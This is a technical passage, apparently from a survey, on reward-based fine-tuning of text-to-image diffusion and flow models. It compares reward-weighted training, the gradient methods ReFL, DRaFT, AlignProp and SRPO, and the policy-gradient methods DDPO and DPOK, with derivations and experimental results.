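The first part raises the probability of generated images in proportion to their reward. The second part does the same for captioned images from the pre-training data, all with equal weight, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Since a diffusion model cannot compute $\log p_\theta(x\mid c)$, the denoising loss stands in for $-\log p_\theta$. In practice, a training step on a generated image therefore minimises

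$$r(c,x)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2.$$

The same substitution works for flow matching, where it gives a lower bound on the log-probability if training weights the noise levels suitably (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*).

Lee and colleagues trained on about 23,000 labelled images, another 16,000 generated images scored only by the reward model, and 625,000 attractive images from LAION. Each of the 10,000 updates used 256 generated images and 256 real ones. Training therefore went through each generated image about 65 times and each real image about four times. They included the real images because so much repetition of a narrow set of pictures risks overfitting.

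### Better counting, slightly worse pictures

For the main test, nine raters compared four images from the tuned model with four from the original on each of 120 prompts. Half of the prompts named objects absent from the labelled data, such as tigers and wolves. When raters judged how well the images matched the prompt, the tuned model won at least seven of the nine votes in half of the comparisons. When they judged fidelity (the quality of the picture itself), the original won at least seven votes in 15% of comparisons and the tuned model did so in 10%.

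The loss of fidelity was uneven. For prompts with familiar objects, the tuned model received more fidelity votes on average than the original in all three categories, though with a very wide spread. Its typical faults were garish colours, duplicated objects and less variety among images for one prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the garish colours came from similar images that had scored well in the training set. The labellers had judged mainly whether the picture matched the prompt, so they could rate an image of a green dog as good even if the green was lurid.

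They also trained versions with less data and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images look more like real photographs.

| Training data | FID | Average reward on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| All of these plus real images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

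Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the distance. Adding the unlabelled images, which required no human effort, improved both measures, and adding the real images brought the distance most of the way back to its original value without lowering the reward. The distance agrees here with the raters' votes on fidelity, although Kirstain and colleagues showed that it is a poor guide to what people like. The reward column is weaker evidence because the training weights came from the same reward model.

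Another comparison makes the gain from training look smaller. Lee and colleagues had the original model draw 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest rewards. Against four random images from the same model, the selected images won at least seven of nine votes on prompt match in 46% of comparisons, almost as often as the tuned model's images had, with no loss of fidelity. In a direct comparison with the selected images, the tuned model's images won by that margin on prompt match in 20% of cases and lost in 10%. On fidelity, they won in 3% and lost in 20%.

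So most of the improvement was available without changing the generator. Stable Diffusion already drew the right number of dogs some of the time, and the reward model could be used to pick out those images. However, with selection the user has to keep generating four images for every one kept. Weighted training requires the extra work only once, but in this experiment it also reduced picture quality somewhat.

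### Where exponential weights come from

Lee and colleagues used the reward itself as the weight without deriving it from an objective. Zhang and colleagues, whose image editor HIVE learned from sentences grading image quality, also tried a weighted loss, and they derived their weights. They started from the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, $p^*(x\mid c) = p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\exp(r(c,x)/\beta)/Z(c)$. Nobody can draw images from $p^*$ before training, but anyone can draw them from the base model $p_{\text{ref}}$ and correct for the difference. For any loss $\ell(x)$,

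$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[\ell(x)] = \int p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\,\ell(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[w(x)\,\ell(x)],$$

$$w(x) = \frac{\exp(r(c,x)/\beta)}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(c,x)/\beta)\big].$$

If $\ell$ is the denoising loss, training on weighted images from the base model has the same expected loss as training on images from the ideal model. *Fenchel Tilting* (Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov, 2026) gives this argument for both noise prediction and flow matching. The weights average to one because $Z(c)$ is the average of the exponentials. With $N$ images for a prompt, the average of their exponentials can replace $Z(c)$, and each image's weight becomes $N$ times its softmax share.

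HIVE's weighted loss is $\exp(r/\beta)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, without the division by $Z(c)$. Omitting $Z(c)$ makes no difference for a network that fits perfectly, because multiplying all the weights for one prompt by a constant doesn't change the best prediction for that prompt. A real network has to trade off accuracy between prompts, so prompts with generally high scores have more influence on training, even though scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

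Zhang and colleagues also generated no new images for this step. They treated the edited pictures already in their training set as samples from the base model, which had learned from them. The reward model scores each picture once, and fine-tuning then takes about as much computation as it would without rewards. The sentence-graded version scored slightly higher than the weighted one on an automatic test of how well an edit followed the instruction while leaving the rest of the picture alone.

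A small example shows how much the form of the weight matters. Suppose the base model generates four images for a prompt, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The table gives each image's share of the total weight under four rules. The last row is the average reward a model would get if it reproduced the images in exactly those proportions. The unweighted average is 0.55.

| Reward | Reward as the weight | Exponential, $\beta = 0.1$ | Keep rewards of 0.5 or more | Keep only the best |
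|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | 93.5% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 4.7% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 1.7% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.09% | 0% | 0% |
| New average reward | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

When each image is weighted by its reward, the worst image gets 9% of the total weight, so the model continues to train on an image that the scorer rates as probably wrong. Exponential weights reduce that share to less than 0.1%.

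The last two columns are filters, which give a weight of 1 to the images they keep and 0 to the rest. The exponential rule gives these same weights if the reward is 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a fail. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the exponential rule approaches keeping only the best image, as RAFT does. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best of the four images already has 99.7% of the weight.

Another defect of using the reward as the weight is that the result depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to all four rewards more than doubles the worst image's share, to 19%, even though the images are the same. With exponential weights, the shares don't change. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem because their rewards run from 0 to 1, but scores from models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have no natural zero, and a negative score would become a negative weight.

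Weights that rise in a straight line do have a justification of their own, from a different penalty. Suppose the objective replaces the KL divergence with half the average of $(w-1)^2$, the squared distance of the weights from one. The ideal weight in Bobrin and colleagues' formula is then

$$w(x) = 1 + \frac{r(c,x) - \bar r(c)}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r(c)$ is the average reward for the prompt, as long as no weight falls below zero. Setting $\beta = \bar r(c)$ gives $w = r/\bar r$, which is Lee and colleagues' weighting within a single prompt. Their loss therefore has a hidden penalty, and its strength is fixed at the average reward. Developers who want a bigger change cannot turn it down, and the penalty is strongest on the prompts that the model already handles well.

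Exponential weights provide that control through $\beta$, but they can concentrate training on very few images. A common way to estimate how many equally weighted images a weighted set is worth is to divide one by the sum of the squared shares of the total weight. For the four images above, the result is 3.3 with the reward as the weight and 1.1 with exponential weights, so in the second case the model learns from little more than one image. If the scorer gave the 0.9 by mistake, 93.5% of the training weight for that prompt goes to a misjudged image. *GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of weighted training on control tasks and DNA sequences, calls such updates over-greedy and tests weights that rise more gently with the reward. A developer can also raise $\beta$ or draw more images per prompt.

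### Reward-weighted regression and the missing likelihood

Lee and colleagues weighted one fixed set of images. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe their method as a single round of a general procedure, reward-weighted regression:

1. Generate images for a set of prompts with the current model.
2. Give each image a weight, either $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$ or the 0 or 1 of a filter.
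3. Train on the weighted denoising loss, then return to step 1.

Their implementation used 10,000 images per round. They computed the softmax separately for each prompt, so easy prompts gained no advantage, and their filter likewise kept the top tenth of images for each prompt. They built the procedure as a baseline for their own policy-gradient method, DDPO, which outperformed it. Their exponential version used a mild weighting, equivalent to $\beta = 5$, so an image that scored one point higher than another got only 22% more weight.

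Black and colleagues also argue that the procedure has no theoretical justification for diffusion models, because the reinforcement-learning result behind exponential weights assumes an exact log-likelihood and the denoising loss is not one. They conclude that the procedure optimises the reward only "very approximately".

Later work weakens this objection. The weighted loss does not need to equal a likelihood if minimising it leads to the right generator. For a squared error, the best prediction is an average, so the best noise prediction at a given noisy latent is

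$$\epsilon^*(z_t,t,c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,w(x)\,\epsilon \mid z_t, c\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,w(x)\mid z_t, c\,]},$$

where the averages run over all the images and noises that could have produced $z_t$. Bobrin and colleagues point out that this is exactly the prediction of a diffusion model trained on the target distribution. With exponential weights the target is $p^*$, so a perfect fit would give the ideal model without anyone computing the probability of an image. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) proves a matching result for flow matching, on the condition that the network is flexible enough. Even the choice of how much to weight each noise level then stops mattering, because every level has its own best prediction.

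The fit is still approximate. A few images per prompt give a rough estimate of $p^*$, especially when one image has nearly all the weight, and no network fits perfectly. The argument also assumes that the model being trained generates the images, and classifier-free guidance breaks this assumption. With guidance, the sampler exaggerates the effect of the prompt, while the usual loss trains the plain prediction. When Black and colleagues trained only the plain prediction, results deteriorated quickly after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance scale badly matched to the model, which made the images for the next round worse. Training the guided prediction solved the problem, but it made no difference in a single round, so methods that train once, like those of Lee and Zhang, don't need it.

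Liu and colleagues describe reward-weighted regression in their survey as simple but less precise in its control than other methods. The derivation suggests that this imprecision comes less from the missing likelihood than from the limited feedback on each image, which is a single non-negative number.

### Why bad images never push the model away

If weights cannot be negative, the lowest possible weight is zero, which removes an image from the loss. An image therefore never pushes the model away from itself, although its probability may still fall as better images gain, because probabilities sum to one. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) makes the same point about exponential weights, with which a poor image still pulls the model towards itself, but less strongly.

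This matters most for prompts that the model gets wrong every time. Suppose four images have rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A softmax within the prompt at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the first one 48% of the weight, so the model trains on the least bad failure as heavily as on a success elsewhere. If the rewards themselves are the weights, the prompt gets less than a quarter of the earlier example's total weight, which is a point in favour of Lee and colleagues' simpler rule. Neither rule uses the failures to show the model what to avoid.

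Negative weights would do so, and one number from the noise prediction is enough to show both the benefit and the danger. Suppose a noisy latent could equally well have come from a good image or a bad one. If it came from the good image, the correct prediction is 0, and if it came from the bad one, it is 1. Give the good image a weight of 1 and the bad image a weight of $w$. The loss for a prediction $y$ is

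$$y^2 + w\,(y-1)^2,$$

and as long as $1 + w$ is positive, its minimum is at $y = w/(1+w)$.

A weight of 0.5 on the bad image gives a prediction of 0.33, between the two images. At a weight of 0 the bad image has no effect and the prediction is 0. A weight of −0.5 gives −1, which is beyond the good image on the side away from the bad one, where non-negative weights cannot move the prediction. At −0.9 the prediction is already −9. At −1.1 the loss has no minimum, because the bad image's negative squared error has no lower bound and now outweighs the good image's positive one. Moving $y$ further away in either direction keeps lowering the loss, so training would drive the prediction towards infinity.

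In a real generator, the danger is greatest at low noise levels. A lightly noised latent has essentially one possible source, and if that image has a negative weight, no other image can balance it. A heavily noised latent could have come from many images, and the good ones can outweigh the bad. *GeMPO* therefore limits how far below zero a weight can go. Some newer online methods add a second squared error that keeps the prediction near that of a recent copy of the model. Passaro and colleagues describe one such method, AdvantageFlow, which makes this term strong enough to keep the total coefficient positive for every image, so that each image's loss has a minimum.

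## Direct tuning: passing the reward's gradient into the model

The gradient of the reward can train the generator to go beyond the images it has already produced, unlike a filter or a non-negative weight. Suppose that only brightness $b$ matters, that the reward is $-(b-0.8)^2$, and that the generator's four images for a prompt have a brightness of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Keeping only the best image trains the generator towards 0.4, and no set of non-negative weights gets further in one round. The slope of the reward is $2(0.8-b)$, which ranges from 0.8 for the best image to 1.4 for the worst. Because the slope is positive for all four images, the gradient trains the generator towards higher brightness even from 0.4, with the strongest signal coming from the worst image.

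The main argument for direct tuning is that the reward's gradient carries information that indirect methods don't use. Xu and colleagues argue that labelling bad images as "weird" helps only indirectly, whereas a gradient leads towards a "better" image. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, object that reinforcement learning "discards useful information" when the reward has a gradient. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, and both teams report much faster training than with the policy-gradient method DDPO. The three groups disagree about how far back through the denoising steps the gradient should go.

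### ReFL: one late step at a time

Sending a gradient back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so Xu and colleagues looked for a way to avoid it. At each of 40 denoising steps, they used ImageReward to score the network's one-step prediction of the finished image. Up to step 15, every prediction scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, the best images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores mostly separated good images from bad ones. Their published plot covers only one prompt with several random starts, so the cut-off at 30 is a rule of thumb.

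Reward feedback learning (ReFL) uses only the late guesses. One round goes as follows:

1. Update the generator on real captioned images with the ordinary denoising loss.
2. Start a new image from pure noise and denoise it to a random point in the last ten steps, without storing anything for a gradient.
3. Run the network once more, this time with gradients, and compute the one-step guess $\hat z_0 = (z_t - \sigma_t\epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$.
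4. Decode the guess into an image $x_\theta$, score it, and pass the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and that single network call.

Step 1 uses the denoising loss unchanged. The loss for step 4 is

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\phi\big(r(c,x_\theta)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ turns a reward into a loss. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.001$ and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on batches of 64 real and 64 generated images. The real images came from a set of 625,000 that an aesthetic scorer had rated highly. They take the place of a KL penalty.

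The paper gives $\phi$ as ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Taken literally, this is backwards, because minimising it would push every positive reward down to zero and ignore the negative ones. A copy of the released training code on Hugging Face has the mapping that works:

$$\phi(r) = \max(0,\; 2 - r).$$

Every image that scores below 2 pushes the reward up with the same force, and images above 2 have no effect. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.13 on real users' prompts, so the limit matters only for images that already score very well, where it removes the incentive to chase extreme scores. This code also leaves out step 1, the loss on real images, so running it unchanged trains the model on the reward alone.

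Because the latent $z_t$ counts as fixed, the gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta r = -\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\;\frac{\partial r}{\partial \hat z_0}\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

The gradient of the denoising loss has the same form as ReFL's: a vector describing how the predicted noise should change, multiplied by $\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial\theta$. In the denoising loss, that vector is the difference between the true noise and the prediction, while in ReFL it comes from the scorer. The released code shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring, so the gradient starts as 150,528 numbers, which the decoder's gradient converts into a direction for the 16,384 numbers of the latent.

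### DRaFT: the gradient of the whole sampler

ReFL scores a guess. Clark and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to score the finished image and take the gradient through everything that produced it. Their method, direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,z_T}\big[r\big(c,\,\text{sample}(\theta,c,z_T)\big)\big],$$

where "sample" stands for the full run of 50 denoising steps and the decoder. There is no KL penalty and no loss on real images.

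Two standard techniques, LoRA and gradient checkpointing, make this fit into memory. Prabhudesai and colleagues use both and give approximate figures for Stable Diffusion. Ordinary training on one image at a time takes about 20 gigabytes, so backpropagating through 50 denoising steps would take about a terabyte. LoRA reduces the number of trained weights from 800 million to 800,000 and halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only the latent that enters each denoising step and reruns the network during the backward pass to recompute the intermediate values the gradient needs. Together, they reduce the total to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor.

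Clark and colleagues then got better results by passing this gradient through only the last $K$ steps, a method called DRaFT-K. The trainer treats the latent that enters those steps as a constant. With $K=1$, there is so little to store that checkpointing is unnecessary.

The gradient from a single last step is noisy, so DRaFT-LV ("low variance") computes extra gradients from each image. It adds new noise to the finished image at the last step's low level, removes it with one network call, scores the result, and adds the new gradient to the old one. Doing this twice per image made training about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and added around 10% to the computation, because generating the image had already taken 50 steps.

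Clark and colleagues also tried to avoid the extra calls to the reward model by computing the score's gradient once, on the finished image, and reusing it for the re-noised copies. Training became unstable, and the model did not learn effectively. They suspect that the gradient at one image doesn't hold for another that is almost identical. If so, the pixel-level directions that make direct tuning attractive are valid only very close to the image they were computed on.

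AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, also starts from the full gradient. They had to shorten it to the last $K$ steps because training with the full gradient soon made the model produce the same image for every prompt. But a fixed $K$ biases training towards effects that show up within a few steps, so they draw $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The tenth step from the end is then included in about 80% of updates and the fortieth in about 20%. Their formula does not scale up the early steps to compensate for being included less often, so a milder bias towards late steps remains.

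Clark and colleagues point out that one algorithm covers DRaFT, its variants and ReFL. It runs the sampler, cuts the gradient at some step, and then either finishes sampling or predicts the final image in one step. AlignProp also fits this scheme.

| Method | Steps that carry the gradient | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One, at random near the end | One-step guess from that step |
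| DRaFT | All | Finished image |
| DRaFT-K | The last $K$ | Finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated on re-noised copies | Finished image and the denoised copies |
| AlignProp | The last $K$, with a new random $K$ each time | Finished image |

If ReFL always picks the very last step, the one-step guess is the finished image and the method is identical to DRaFT-1.

### A disagreement about the last step

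Xu and colleagues warn against exactly that case. They write that keeping only the gradient of the last denoising step made training "very unstable" and gave bad results, and this is why they pick the step at random. Clark and colleagues found the last step alone to be the best trade of reward for computation. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the HPSv2 score and measured the same score on separate test prompts:

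| Gradient passes through | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.270 |
| All 50 steps | 0.303 |
| Last 30 steps | 0.312 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| Last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| Last step (DRaFT-1) | 0.347 |
| Last step with re-noising (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |
| One random step out of the last 20 (ReFL) | 0.343 |

Five steps score slightly higher than one but require more computation. The training target is also the evaluation score, so the table measures only how well each version raises that score, not what people think of the images.

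Xu and colleagues give no figures for the instability, so its cause is hard to identify. Clark and colleagues' use of LoRA is a more plausible explanation than gradient clipping or classifier-free guidance. They train only small added matrices, which limits how far a noisy gradient can move the model, while the released ReFL code updates every weight of the denoising network. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set length, does not explain the difference. Clark and colleagues clipped throughout, but their DRaFT-1 results barely changed when they varied the limit from 0.001 to 1,000. They also train with classifier-free guidance and Xu and colleagues do not, but this is an unlikely cause because adding guidance to ReFL made little difference.

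AlignProp's results reverse Clark and colleagues' ordering. With HPSv2 as the reward, Prabhudesai and colleagues reached an average of 3.30 with a random $K$, 3.14 with $K=10$ and 2.91 with $K=1$. Their scores appear to be on a scale ten times larger than Clark and colleagues'. If so, their best model, at 0.330 on the smaller scale, scored below Clark and colleagues' DRaFT-1, and their $K=1$ run may have stopped too early to show how high a score $K=1$ can reach.

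In 500 human comparisons per question, raters preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's 71.2% of the time for quality and 65.0% for matching the prompt. The preference is clear, but the methods differ in more than how many sampling steps the gradient passes through, since ReFL also stops the sampler early and scores an estimate of the final image.

### Why long chains go wrong

It is odd that the full gradient does worst in Clark and colleagues' table, since it is the only correct gradient of the objective that they set out to maximise. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, trace the trouble to a product. A flow-matching sampler computes each latent from the one before by $z_{i-1} = z_i - h_i v_\theta(z_i)$, where $h_i$ is the size of the step and $v_\theta$ the predicted velocity. The effect of an early latent $z_k$ on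 the finished one is therefore

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_k} = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(I - h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_i)}{\partial z_i}\right),$$

with the factors multiplied in the order of the steps. Each factor is a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. If every factor stretches a direction by 10%, 50 of them stretch it 117-fold, and at 20% the figure is about 9,100. A direction that shrinks by 10% each time ends up at half a percent of its original size. The gradient for an early step can thus be enormous or close to nothing, depending on small properties of the network that have little to do with the quality of the image.

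Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew with $K$, in line with this account. Tight clipping helped the 50-step version considerably but did not close the gap. Clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so any few exploding terms that dominate the direction still dominate it afterwards. For $K$ above 30, the gradient was nearly at right angles to that of DRaFT-1, even though both versions have the same objective.

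### What late steps can change

Cutting the gradient short prevents it from exploding but also removes any signal about the early steps, which determine the picture's layout. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off a tuned model's LoRA weights for ten steps at a time and showed that the early steps mainly contributed the image's content and the late ones its fine detail. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for diffusion models, similarly describes the core structure as largely fixed by the late stage, where further optimisation mostly amplifies local detail and risks overfitting to the reward.

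If a prompt asks for three dogs and the half-finished image has two, a gradient that reaches only the last ten steps can improve the fur, but it carries no signal about the earlier steps that left out the third dog. Moving ReFL's random step earlier would not solve this, because up to step 15 the one-step prediction of the final image is a blur that scores badly however good the result will be, and reward models are trained on finished images.

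Training only on late steps can still affect an image's content, because the same network handles every noise level. Clark and colleagues trained a model on only the last step, then used the tuned weights for just part of the sampling. Using them for the last two steps changed the images little. The images changed substantially only when the tuned weights were used for at least 10 to 20 steps, and using them early in the chain also helped. A larger DRaFT-LV model, trained on a mixture of three scores, almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when the prompt asked for one, while the base model did so less than half the time.

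Gradients from the late denoising steps also alter composition as a side effect, because the early steps use the same weights. The training objective doesn't measure whether this change to the early steps is an improvement.

### Reaching the early steps

*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces DRTune, which removes the product in the formula above instead of shortening it. DRTune picks a few evenly spaced steps across the whole sampling run and blocks the gradient at the network's input. This deletes $\partial v_\theta/\partial z_i$ from every factor and leaves only $I$, so multiplying the factors neither grows nor shrinks the gradient. Each chosen step then receives the reward's gradient directly, even near the start. Given the same computation, DRTune reached higher rewards than earlier methods on a benchmark of seven reward functions.

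What DRTune gives up is any account of how steps depend on each other. A change at an early step alters the latents that later steps receive, and the later predictions change in response. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, keep part of this dependence. Their trainer generates an image in the normal way, picks two random times $k > j$ from the run, and pretends that the sampler went from $z_k$ to the image in two leaps:

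$$\hat z_j = z_k - (k-j)\,v_\theta(z_k), \qquad \hat z_0 = z_j - j\,v_\theta(z_j).$$

The leaps are too crude to produce a good image, so the trainer uses them only for the gradient. The reward model scores the real image, and the second leap starts from the real $z_j$. The gradient then has three terms:

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial \theta} = -j\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_j)}{\partial\theta} - (k-j)\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_k)}{\partial\theta} + \gamma\, j(k-j)\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_j)}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_k)}{\partial\theta}.$$

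With $k = 0.9$ and $j = 0.5$, the later step has a weight of 0.5 and the earlier one a weight of 0.4. The last term, with a weight of $0.2\gamma$, captures the dependence between them. It contains a single matrix factor, so it cannot explode the way a product of 50 can, and $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, shrinks it further. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the dependence, as DRTune does. The loss also gives more weight to leaps that land close to the real latents and, like ReFL, stops counting the reward above a threshold.

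Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the FLUX.1-dev model with LeapAlign, which did better than ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DRTune on several preference scorers. It also did better on GenEval, a rule-based test of object counts, colours and positions. The GenEval result is more relevant here because the early steps determine counts and positions.

Wang and colleagues see a flaw in the leaps. The scorer computes its gradient at the real image, but the trainer applies that gradient to a path that ends somewhere else. The longer the leap, the larger the gap, and they report that training becomes unstable when it gets too large. Their own framework, FlowBP, starts from the fact that the sampler's output is a sum,

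$$z_0 = z_N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\,v_\theta(z_i).$$

One method saves every latent and velocity from a normal run, then recomputes a few of the velocities with gradients switched on and reuses the saved values for the rest. The sum still gives exactly the image from the normal run. Memory use depends on how many velocities are recomputed, not on the number of sampling steps.

Like Clark and colleagues, they treat the existing methods as settings of one scheme, now with four choices: which image to score, which steps to train, how to weight them, and how much gradient to pass from a later step to an earlier one. They tested three new combinations. One trains a spread of steps with no gradient between them, another passes a controlled amount across a single link between steps, and the last keeps LeapAlign's two leaps but approximates each with several velocities instead of one. On three flow-matching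 models, all three beat the earlier direct methods on most measures. The success of the version with no gradient between steps suggests that covering the early steps matters more than tracking how the steps interact.

### Known noise and a relative reward

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, get to the early steps without going back through the sampler at all. Their technique, Direct-Align, takes a finished image and adds noise $\epsilon$ that the trainer itself has drawn, giving $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$. Since the trainer knows the noise, it could subtract all of it and recover the image perfectly. It subtracts most of it and lets the network predict only a small share, $\Delta\sigma$:

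$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t} = z_0 + \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta).$$

The result is the original image plus a small multiple of the network's error. In a flow-matching model at 75% noise, the ordinary one-step estimate multiplies that error by 3. With $\Delta\sigma = 0.025$ the multiple is 0.1, so the reward model receives a nearly clean image and can give a sensible gradient at a stage where ReFL's estimate would be blurry. However, the method is less realistic about sampling, because the formula assumes that something else removes the remaining noise perfectly, whereas in use the network has to remove it.

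The full method, semantic relative preference optimization (SRPO), also changes the reward. Scorers built on CLIP compare an image with a text, so Shen and colleagues score each image twice, with a desirable phrase such as "realistic" added to the prompt and then with an undesirable one. The reward is the difference:

$$r = f_{\text{img}}(x)^{\top}(C_1 - C_2),$$

where $f_{\text{img}}(x)$ is the scorer's representation of the image and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are those of the two texts. If the scorer likes reddish images whatever the text, that liking raises both scores and largely cancels out.

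Training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 took 5.3 GPU hours. Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts, before and after training. The share rated excellent overall rose from 5.3% to 29.4%, and the share rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%. The average HPSv2.1 score did not change, even though the method derived its training signal from that score.

Most of SRPO's gain came from its reward rather than from training the early steps. In the same table, Direct-Align with the ordinary reward also trained those steps, but raters called only 3.9% of its images excellent, fewer than for the untuned model. In Shen and colleagues' own implementations, ReFL got 3.1% and DRaFT-LV 4.7%. Training the early steps still helped. When Shen and colleagues left them out, realism fell and artefacts such as oversaturation became more common. In a separate test with PickScore,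 annotators marked far more images as too smooth, too saturated or short of detail when the model was trained only on the last quarter of the noise levels than when it was trained on the first quarter.

Direct-Align needs a clean starting image, which can be generated or real. Realism improved further when Shen and colleagues used real photographs instead of generated images. Training then closely resembles ordinary denoising training on a chosen set of images with known noise, except that the scorer's gradient determines the direction in which the prediction changes.

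## Policy gradients and preference losses: methods that fit neither label

Direct methods need a differentiable scorer, but many useful signals are not differentiable, such as an object detector's count, the size of an image file or a person's choice between two images. Filters and non-negative weights can use such signals but cannot push the model away from its failures. Policy-gradient methods can push it away using only one number per image. Preference losses need only a label for the better image in each pair.

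### Reinforcing each denoising step

Xu and colleagues had ruled out reinforcement learning because a diffusion model gives no likelihood for a finished image. A month later, Black and colleagues showed that the method doesn't need one. Their algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats every denoising step as a decision. The prompt, the noise level and the current latent describe the situation, the next latent is the decision, and the reward arrives only after the last step. The sampler draws the next latent as

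$$z_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(z_t,t,c) + \eta_t\,\xi,$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the mean that the network predicts, $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\eta_t$ is a fixed spread. The probability of each decision is therefore easy to compute exactly.

The average reward over images equals the average over the chains that produce them, so nobody has to add up all the chains that could lead to one particular image. A chain's probability is a product over steps and its logarithm is a sum, which gives

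$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(c,z_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)\right].$$

For a single step, the gradient of the log-probability is $\xi/\eta_t$ multiplied by $\partial\mu_\theta/\partial\theta$. The denoising loss and ReFL also multiply a vector by the network's derivative. In DDPO, that vector is the noise the sampler added, and the update moves the prediction towards that noise if the reward is positive and away from it if the reward is negative. Most of the 16,384 random numbers in $\xi$ have nothing to do with the score, and without the reward's gradient, their effect cancels out only over many images.

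The formula holds only for images from the current weights, so each batch would allow just one update. To get more out of a batch, Black and colleagues compare the probability of each step under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated the image:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)}, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big)\right].$$

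The advantage $A$ is the image's reward minus the average for its prompt, divided by the spread of the rewards. If the advantage is positive, raising a step's probability above $1+\delta$ times its old value does not increase the objective further, and if it is negative, neither does lowering the probability below $1-\delta$ times its old value. Black and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0001, much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning, and made four updates from every 256 images.

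The experiments with DDPO used rewards that are hard to express in a prompt. One was the file size of the image after JPEG compression. For another, a vision-language model described the image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. DDPO beat reward-weighted regression at both increasing and decreasing file size, and on an aesthetic score.

DDPO improved on some training prompts that the base model never managed, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues attribute this to successes on other prompts, since training on one prompt alone would give no signal if every image failed. The tuned model also got better at depicting activities outside its training set, such as an animal taking an exam. DDPO can therefore produce a better image for a prompt than the best one already available if the model succeeds on related prompts.

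### Charging for distance from the base model

DDPO has no KL penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar policy gradient at the same time and added one. Fan and colleagues charge for each step separately and prove that the sum of these charges is never smaller than the divergence between the distributions of finished images:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(z_0\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(z_0\mid c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\eta_t^2}\right].$$

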